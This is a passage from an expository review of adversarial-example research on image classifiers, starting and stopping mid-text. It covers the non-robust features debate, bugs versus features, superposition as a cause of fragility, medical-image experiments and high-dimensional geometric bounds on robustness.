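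These results are stronger evidence than the formal definition suggests. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the definition also covers some uninteresting cases. Suppose a feature is the sum of a robust, predictive part and a part that varies widely under small changes to the image but has no predictive value. The sum is useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part doesn't help classification. If all non-robust features were like this, the alterations would mostly change the useless part, and a network that learned from them would do no better than chance on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too broad but argue that such cases can't explain their experimental results.

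*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* also gives some mathematical support for the idea that networks can learn from mislabelled images. It finds that, for a network with one hidden layer, changes to just a few pixels can contain enough information about a class for a new network to generalise. The result assumes that the training images are mutually orthogonal when written as vectors, which real photographs are not.

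A rival explanation accounts for the experimental result without fragile patterns that predict labels in ordinary images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all inputs. The classifier's boundary stays close to this sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the pictures of guacamole. An attack pushes a cat down through the boundary, and the new training set labels the result "guacamole". A new network trained on this set learns to put its boundary above the pushed image, which leaves the original cat on the correct side. Both explanations predict that the new network will recognise real cats, so the relabelling experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

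### Why the same alteration fools different networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that changes tailored to one network often fooled another trained on different images. Both networks may have learned the same fragile patterns because those patterns predict labels throughout the distribution. That would explain the result better than accidental faults particular to each network.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network architectures on the fixed-order set made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that learns well from this set must be good at picking up the fragile features that the ResNet-50 uses, so the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should also be more likely to fool normally trained networks of that architecture. Architectures that learned better from the set did tend to be fooled more often when trained normally. This also held when an attack counted as successful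 only if the second network gave the attacker's intended answer.

Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some other reason. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed alterations designed not to transfer. Networks couldn't learn to classify from them, which supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it also means that some adversarial examples don't use such features.

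### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a mathematical model in which fragility comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is normally distributed with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it chooses the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies by

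sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. In effect, the classifier measures a shift δ in standard deviations of the data, using the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ). The constraint on the adversary limits the Euclidean length of δ, which is a proxy for how close two inputs seem to a human. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a shift of small Euclidean length has a large Mahalanobis distance.

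For example, suppose an input with label y = ±1 has two independent coordinates with means 2y and 0.2y and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative. A linear classifier that weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance gives the first a weight of 2/1 = 2 and the second a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20. It is right on 99.8% of unaltered inputs, but a shift of Euclidean length 0.4, mostly in the second coordinate, reduces its accuracy to 49.4%.

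The paper's first theorem gives the extra loss that an adversary causes. Let v₁ to v_d be the variances of the data along d independent directions, and let C set the penalty that the adversary pays for a longer shift. Then

extra loss = Σ ( C·vᵢ / (C·vᵢ − 1) )² − d

The theorem states a penalty on the length of the shift, but the proof in effect uses the squared length. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 200, the variances in the example give an extra loss of 3.01, while two equal variances with the same total give 0.04. This loss measures how improbable the shifted inputs are under the learned model, so it isn't an error rate. The extra loss depends only on C and the shape of the data, because standard training has already learned the distribution perfectly.

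The second theorem describes training against an adversary with a small limit, for a slightly simplified problem that approaches the original as the number of dimensions grows. The learned means stay correct, but each variance v becomes

v/2 + 1/λ + √( v/λ + v²/4 )

where λ falls as the adversary's limit rises. As an illustration, λ = 10 changes the variances in the example from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.137. The weights become 1.68 and 1.46, so the second coordinate loses most of its influence. Accuracy under a shift of 0.4 rises from 49.4% to 94.9%, and accuracy on unaltered inputs falls slightly, to 98.5%.

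Robust training has added artificial uncertainty to the coordinate that the adversary can exploit. Ilyas and colleagues compare it to a prior, an assumption not drawn from the data about which features a classifier should use. Robust training also changes the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. In the example, the angle between this direction and the line joining the two class means falls from 79 degrees to 35. A third theorem proves a version of this for the least favourable means, and the result may explain why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

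### Medical images

The original experiments used images of everyday objects and animals. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images from MedMNIST, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound. They trained a WideResNet on each collection, shifted the correctly classified training images towards random target classes by changing each value by up to 4/255, and trained new networks on the results.

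All five new networks did clearly better than chance on unaltered test images. Balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 59.24% on the tissue slides in PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on the chest X-rays in PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%). The study didn't include the fixed-order control, so leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

Mouton and colleagues then compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones on MedMNIST-C, which applies blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression to the test images. The table gives their results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans.

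| Images and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images | Ordinary images under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Choosing between these networks by test accuracy would favor the one that is less robust to corruption. On most of the collections, the accuracy of networks trained only on non-robust features also fell to slightly above chance when the images were corrupted, which fits the view that such features caused the normal networks' losses. On PneumoniaMNIST, however, the network trained on non-robust features performed well on corrupted images, and adversarial training didn't give the best result on them.

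The corrupted scores are averages over many types of damage, so they can hide failures on a single type, such as the failures of robust CIFAR-10 networks on foggy images. Mouton and colleagues caution that their images were small and the corruptions artificial, and that training on similar corruptions might have narrowed the gap.

### Misleading features in unaltered images

A feature's usefulness is an average over inputs, so a useful feature can still indicate the wrong class on many of them. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, a single feature does so almost 49% of the time. Fragile features probably mislead classifiers on some ordinary photographs too.

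Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, without altering the images:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The Jammed Set consists of the 2,140 images that only the robust network labelled correctly. It makes up 4.28% of all the images and about 18% of the standard network's errors. In comparisons with 17 robust networks of several architectures, the share of jammed images ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

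Disagreement alone is weak evidence that non-robust features were the cause, because any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some images. Zhang and colleagues therefore filtered out fine detail and ran the standard network again. It now labelled 31.8% of the Jammed Set correctly. Its accuracy fell to 85.1% on the images both networks had originally labelled correctly. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy to 23.7% on the 5,002 images it alone had labelled correctly.

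Fine detail therefore seems to cause some errors but prevent many more. The milder filter corrected about 680 jammed images and spoiled about 4,900 of those that both networks had got right. There is also a selection effect, because the standard network scores 0% on the Jammed Set by definition and any disturbance can only improve its score. Random guessing among 1,000 classes wouldn't produce 31.8%, but the network may often have ranked the right label a close second before the filter was applied.

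Fine detail that leads the standard network to a wrong label in one image rarely leads it to the same wrong label in another. Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of jammed images with the coarse structure of images that both networks had labelled correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the detail must have misled it through its relation to the rest of the original image.

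The set of jammed images also changes easily. Cropping 2% at the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 others. The sets for different architectures typically shared less than 15% of the images that appeared in either set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small changes affect which images fail but don't make failures less common. A simpler explanation would be that many jammed images lie close to a boundary between two labels, where almost any change can switch the network's answer. The filter results are some evidence that fragile features mislead networks on natural images, but they don't rule out this explanation.

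### What average success selects for

A network can fit the labels in the fixed-order training set either by following the fragile patterns or by recognising the visible object and naming the next class in the order. The two methods give different answers on ordinary images, so testing on those images shows which one standard training produces. Ilyas and colleagues found that the trained network gave the first method's answer on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the second's on 16.2%, so standard training did not favour the features that people use. When they made the alterations with a robust network, which left the fragile patterns weak, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

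On ordinary photographs, the two kinds of feature usually agree, so a network can lower its loss by using both. The resulting classifier can be fragile even when a perfect one exists. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one boundary classifies every input correctly and withstands every permitted change. Training with any standard loss finds a different boundary that is equally accurate but fragile, because it also relies on a second predictive coordinate. Adversarial training finds the robust boundary by ignoring that coordinate.

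In arguments about selection, a high test score is therefore good evidence that a network has found patterns that predict the label across the data distribution, but not that those patterns will still predict the label after a small change to the input. Standard training does not separate patterns that survive such a change from patterns that don't.

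## Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The relabelling experiments showed that many adversarial examples contain patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs, but not that all of them do. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, along with replies. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In World 1, an attack moves an image in directions that don't help to classify new images, and the classifier responds to them because of some flaw of its own. In World 2, those directions do help, and the attack reverses them. World 1 adversarial examples are known as bugs.

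### Alterations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran set out to make bugs on purpose. An ordinary attack with projected gradient descent (PGD) may pick up patterns that belong to the target class. For example, pushing a dog towards "plane" might make the picture bluer, because planes usually have sky behind them. To keep such patterns out, he trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks f₁ to f₁₀ on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then searched for alterations that minimise

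L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten extra networks

Here L is the loss, f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the original label. The first term is low when f classifies the altered input as t, and the second is low when the other ten networks still classify it as y. The search therefore favours changes that fool only f.

With changes of up to 8/255 per value, this method fooled f almost as often as PGD did (98.6% against 99.6%). But a newly trained network that was not used in the search gave the target answer on 52.1% of the PGD examples and only 0.8% of Nakkiran's.

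He then repeated the fixed-order experiment, in which every altered image has the label of the next class in the list:

| Alterations in the training set | Right answers on ordinary test images | Answers naming the next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length up to 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

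Networks trained on Nakkiran's images mostly learned to recognise the visible object and name the next class. This result doesn't rule out that the target's patterns were present but masked by those of the original class, which the second term of the loss strengthens. Crawford and colleagues tested this by using random targets, so that the original class gave no clue to the label and its patterns couldn't mask the target's. A network trained on these images scored 11.3% on ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 62.0% for a network trained on ordinary PGD examples, which makes masking an unlikely explanation.

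The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained followed the fragile patterns more often than the visible object, but the PGD rows show that Nakkiran's network followed the visible object more often at 8/255. He used a smaller ResNet, different limits and only ten attack steps, so the preference seems to depend on the set-up.

Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. In Nakkiran's example, each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an adversary moves every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which suggests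 that the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. Their thesis was that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs won't remove every adversarial example. They hadn't meant to claim that bugs don't exist, or that the dataset alone causes adversarial examples. They also counted Nakkiran's examples, which don't transfer between models and contain no useful features for a model to learn, as support for their account of transfer. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't establish how common each kind of adversarial example is.

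### How much the robust features leak

When the target labels are random, traces of robust features can leak into the relabelled images. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. The attack then raises the feature's correlation with the random labels from zero to 0.1.

If every cat is instead labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the attack only weakens the feature from 1 to 0.9, and the feature's correlation with the swapped labels is −0.9.

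Goh (2019) measured the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* using ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. The robustness of a linear feature can be calculated exactly, so checking it required no attack. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only these features, then tested it on ordinary images. It scored 23.5% when the training targets were random and 6.81% when they followed the fixed order.

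Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the result for Restricted ImageNet, since Ilyas and colleagues' network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 with random targets. Leakage looks more important when compared with the lower total. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because robust features that aren't linear could carry more. The fixed-order figure is below chance, as expected from the example with cats and dogs, so Goh found no leakage there. The fixed-order experiment is therefore much better evidence for useful fragile features.

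### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and used it to label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

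In Wallace's view, a new network can learn from the relabelled adversarial examples because their labels come from a trained network. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network acquires what another has learned by training on its outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that if agreement with the first network were enough for a new network to learn the real classes, Nakkiran's examples should have worked too, because the first network gave nearly all of them their assigned labels. Yet a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes. Engstrom and colleagues add that passing on useful features is what they had proposed. Their reply seems right about Nakkiran's examples, but Wallace's narrower point still holds. A network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial alteration, so learning from wrong labels isn't in itself a sign of fragile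 features.

### Do fragile features help with other tasks?

All of these experiments trained networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile features also help networks that learn without labels. They used Ilyas and colleagues' methods to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on them with four objectives: label prediction; contrastive learning, where a network learns to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of a picture; masked image modelling, where it learns to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, where it learns to remove added noise.

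They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's outputs and tested it on ordinary photographs. They measured relative usefulness, which is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same objective gives with ordinary training images. The lowest score across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with label prediction but only 0.141 with diffusion. Robust features scored 0.880 with label prediction and 0.861 with diffusion.

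Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective and not real features. The results support calling them shortcuts tied to one objective, but whether they are real features depends on what "real" means. Under the original definition, a feature only has to correlate with the label in photographs, and that correlation doesn't depend on the training method. Training without labels may also do little to make a network learn a faint pattern taken from a label classifier.

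The other training objectives had their own fragile patterns. Training on images built to carry a contrastive network's fragile patterns gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning and 18.71% with label prediction.

Their results on transfer are harder to fit into a simple version of World 2. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained to predict labels, but poorly between models trained on different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. If fragile patterns were in the data for any learner to find, one would expect attacks to transfer better between objectives. The result doesn't refute Engstrom and colleagues, who had already allowed that a network might not pick up every useful pattern in its data, but it does mean that the data can't be the whole explanation.

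### Sorting adversarial examples

Crawford and colleagues used their four comparison networks, trained from different starting weights, to measure how often attacks use each kind of weakness. They scored each successful attack by how far it moved the four networks' average output, divided by the typical distance between their outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which compare probability distributions. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' output as much as switching between real images of the two classes typically does. A score near 0 means that it barely changed their output.

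The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1, which suggests that they were bugs:

| Largest change per value | Normally trained network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs seem to need smaller changes than shared features do. The 0.2% means that ordinary PGD rarely ends up at a bug when it can make changes of up to 8/255. A normal network still has bugs at that limit, since Nakkiran found them whenever he looked.

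Small random crops, rotations and colour changes also affect the two kinds differently. With adversarial perturbations of up to 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label after these transformations, while 85.7% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label.

In the study's repeat of the robust-dataset experiment, standard training on images rebuilt with a robust network gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Training on images rebuilt with a normal network also gave 2.0%, so the robust filter offered no advantage at this limit. The advantage was large at 3/255, where robust accuracy was 42.2% with the filter and 3.4% without it.

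These numbers are consistent with the original experiment, which measured robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps per value. At that length, Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a network trained on a robust dataset and found 18.93% accuracy under attack, close to the original 21.85%. For changes of up to 4/255 per value, they found 12.37%. Training on the rebuilt images does make a network more robust, but only to very small changes.

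Crawford and colleagues proposed that fragile features return during training on the rebuilt images. To test this, they used the newly trained network as the filter for a second round of rebuilding. The resulting images looked much more like those rebuilt with a normal network than those rebuilt with a robust one.

Their sorting method treats a failure that several networks share as a sign of a feature in the data, but networks could also share a failure because similar training leads them to store information in the same way.

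### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition is one way adversarial examples could arise without carrying a useful feature. In research on the inner workings of networks, a feature is usually a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal outputs. A layer with two units can hold only two directions at right angles. If it has to represent three features, at least two of the directions will overlap, and activating one feature will then change the value the network computes for another. Representing more features than the layer has units is called superposition, and the unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference.

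Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i, and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The layer stores the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, a later layer projects this sum onto vⱼ, which gives

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero for directions at right angles.

For example, suppose a layer with two units represents three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

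v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so the reading of feature 1 is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever a₁ is above 0.5, and the network outputs "yes" whenever its reading is above 0.5. An input with strengths 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05 gives a reading of 0.55, so the network correctly outputs "yes".

Suppose an adversary can change each strength by up to 0.04. It lowers the first to 0.56 and raises the others to 0.09. The right answer is still "yes", because 0.56 is above 0.5, but the reading is 0.56 − 0.045 − 0.045 = 0.47, so the network outputs "no". With three units and directions at right angles, the reading would have been 0.56 and the answer correct. Half of the drop in the reading came from features irrelevant to the question.

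The effect grows with the number of features, as it does for the linear scores discussed earlier. If 100 other features each overlap with feature 1 by 0.1, changing all of them by 0.04 can move the reading of feature 1 by 0.4. Most features are absent on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small and removing it would barely reduce the training loss.

Whether overlap is harmful depends on how the features overlap and what the network has to work out from them. Suppose the network in the example only has to identify the strongest of the three features. The difference between its first two readings is always 1.5(a₁ − a₂), because feature 3 interferes equally with both, and the same holds for the other pairs. The network therefore gives the right answer on every input without a tie, despite the superposition.

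### Experiments on superposition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to name the class with the most evidence in an input. They could recalculate the right answer after every alteration, so they counted only real errors. When the middle layer had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and the alterations that PGD found closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This is good evidence of causation in these networks because the experimenters controlled the number of units.

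They also found that attacks can transfer without any fragile pattern in the data. When they made classes tend to occur together in a fixed circular order, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the classes were independent, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred. A score based on shared failures, such as the one Crawford and colleagues used, might therefore count some encoding faults as features of the data.

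The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a type of image network, and used the overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the classes not involved in it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two units in that layer but 0.16 with ten. These correlations cover only successful attacks, so attacks still succeeded with ten units even though interference in the last layer explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

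Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was present. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into each unit, and attacks of 10% of the average input length generally did more damage, though the damage dipped where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and the normal networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

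These are interventions, but making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the superposition, so the experiment doesn't isolate superposition as the cause. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, have made the networks harder to attack. That's plausible, but varying the number of units on a fixed task, as Stevinson and colleagues did, is a cleaner test.

For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features, and treated lower error as a sign of less superposition. The more robust networks had lower errors. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a one-step attack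 raised it only to 128. The lower errors show that adversarial training affects a proxy for superposition, but not that superposition makes real classifiers fragile. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to test this by varying superposition in a real network.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack. He used the same kind of toy network but with 30 strong features, whose values were multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, whose values were multiplied by 0.2, to stand in for non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the normally trained network dropped none.

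Adversarial training clearly caused the difference, but the experiment's design made it likely. When a fifth of the features are active, an attack of 10% of the average input length has a length of about 1.3, while the active weak features together have a typical length of only about 0.7. The attack can overwhelm them all at once, so a network gains little by representing them. The experiment can't distinguish fragile features from weak ones. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently drops more features, so the results don't show how general the effect is.

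If he is right, the finding weakens part of the case for superposition as the main cause. Robust networks would have less superposition because they had dropped fragile features, so the reduction could be a by-product of robustness. The ResNet-18 results fit that account as well as they fit the one Gorton and Lewis prefer.

### Why the source of the fault matters

If a classifier is fragile because it relies on fragile patterns that predict the label, more photographs of the same kind won't help, because they will contain the same patterns and make the correlation clearer. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the classifier was fitted to the exact data distribution and was still fragile. Fixing this fragility requires different data or a training objective that penalises fragile patterns.

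A fault in the encoding could disappear without any change to the data, as it did when Stevinson and colleagues gave their toy networks a unit for every class. Gorton and Lewis expect a drawback to removing superposition, because it lets a network do what would otherwise take a much larger one. Adding units may also not be enough, because training can leave them nearly unused. In one vision transformer, about 29 of the 384 available dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. With a stronger penalty on large weights, a common setting in ordinary training, the number fell to 6 and the attacks followed the pattern of interference more closely.

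Fixing one fault can also leave another in place. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its *weights* don't raise the loss much. Accuracy under input changes of 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of bugs among the remaining successful attacks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average input change needed to manipulate the features that networks share stayed at about 3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

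## Why training to low average error leaves errors near most inputs

A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of inputs can still have errors close to most inputs, although in principle its errors could all lie in a region far from everything it gets right. Two bodies of theory explain why. Geometric theory shows that in a space with many dimensions, even a very improbable set can lie a short distance from almost every point. Theory about training shows that when several classifiers fit the data equally well, gradient descent can converge to a fragile one.

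### Rare errors at short distances

A classifier's error set is the set of inputs it gets wrong. If an adversary can move any input by up to a distance r, the adversary succeeds on every input within r of the error set. The adversary's success rate is therefore the probability that an input falls in the error set after we widen the set by r in every direction.

An isoperimetric inequality identifies which shape of a given size grows least when a border of fixed width is added. In the plane, that shape is a disc. If adding a narrow border makes the slowest-growing error set cover half of the probability, it does the same for every other error set with the same initial probability.

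Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, apply this argument to n-bit strings, all equally likely. Distance is the number of bits the adversary flips. The slowest-growing sets are Hamming balls, each made up of all strings within a given number of flips of a central string. For any classifier with a 1% error rate, fewer than 1.17√n flips are enough to raise the error rate to 50% as n grows, and fewer than 2.34√n raise it to 99%. An attack counts as a success only if the classifier is wrong about the altered string, so the theorem doesn't need to assume that flips leave the right answer unchanged.

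For n = 10,000, the first bound is about 117 bits. Suppose the error set is a ball around the string of all ones, which contains every string with enough ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, and about 1% of strings have more than 5,116. Half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, so they need at most about 117 flips to become errors. For any other error set of the same size, half of all strings are also within about 117 flips of an error.

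The adversary changes only 1.17% of the string. Because the bound grows only as √n, this share falls as strings get longer, from 11.7% of a 100-bit string to about 0.12% of a million-bit one.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains a similar calculation for normally distributed points. Here the slowest-growing set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Whether a random point lies beyond the boundary depends only on its displacement at right angles to it. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, so does that displacement. A boundary with 1% of points beyond it is therefore 2.33σ from the centre, whatever the number of dimensions.

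A random point is typically σ√n from the centre, a distance that grows with the number of dimensions, n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is about 55σ. A random displacement of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, while a displacement of just over 2.33σ straight towards the boundary always causes one.

This distance grows slowly as errors become rarer. An error rate of one in a million puts the boundary at 4.75σ, about twice as far away as an error rate of 1% does, and one in a billion puts it at 6σ.

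### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on a problem simple enough to check against a theorem. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates, drawn at random from one of two spheres centered on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The label says which sphere the point is on. A simple rule labels every point correctly by comparing its distance from the origin with 1.15.

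In "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer et al. trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the altered points stay on the inner sphere, their correct label is certain and they belong to the data distribution. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie outside the distribution.

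For a classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal probability function. The slowest-growing error set is a cap, the part of the sphere that a flat cut removes. With 500 dimensions the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million, so a distance of 0.18 is unsurprising even in a network that made no errors in the test.

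Gilmer and colleagues tested 60 networks of three designs at several stages of training, and the measured distances were always close to this limit. On this problem, then, rearranging the errors would hardly help, and a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer of them.

They also studied a simpler network whose behaviour they could write down exactly. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

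where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1. It is right on every input exactly when all the coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. When training used a continual supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range. When it used a fixed set of one million points, at least 325 of them did not, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points.

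The network can score almost perfectly because the errors in its coefficients cancel. At a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly even if many individual coefficients are wrong. But if α₁ is 1.3, the point on the inner sphere with z₁ = 1 and every other coordinate zero has a sum of 1.3, so the network places it on the outer sphere. Random sampling almost never produces a point so dominated by one coordinate, but an adversary can move towards one.

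In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started with all the coefficients correct and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst loss rose sharply, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Low loss requires confident answers as well as correct ones, so training kept adjusting the classifier even though it had no errors left to fix. Training on average loss can reach a perfect solution, as it did for the network trained on new points, but it doesn't necessarily stop there.

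The geometry of the two spheres doesn't force a classifier to make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links points closer together than a set distance. Points on the inner sphere then form one large connected group, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated, and small changes to the points don't alter this pattern. According to the paper, the method gives a nearly perfect classifier from a modest amount of data, even against an adversary.

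### Photographs are not spheres

Natural images don't follow any of these distributions. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds, like the others proved by then, don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much the objection matters for MNIST's handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error set containing about 1% of the digits by making a flat cut across the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 to the errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%. Errors can lie far from most digits because digits vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the others. A cut across a direction in which digits vary little produced an error set that contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away on average.

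Geometrically, the MNIST network's errors could therefore be about five times as far away as they are. In the CIFAR-10 scores on RobustBench, the best robust model makes slightly more errors on unaltered images than the ordinary model, but AutoAttack finds errors close to far fewer images. This suggests that geometry alone doesn't explain why the ordinary model's errors are so close, because if it did, a model with more errors could not have done so much better.

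People also don't seem to have errors near every photograph, which suggests that a robust way of recognising photographs exists. This is consistent with the theorems, because they apply only to classifiers that make some errors, and researchers usually define the right answer as the one people give, so people have no errors by definition. Human vision may still have weaknesses, since Diochnos and colleagues mention work on altered images that may fool people who have little time to look.

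### Errors under noise

Ford and colleagues got round the problem of the unknown distribution by adding normally distributed noise to photographs. Whatever the distribution of photographs, the noisy copies of one photograph follow a known distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly. If a classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within

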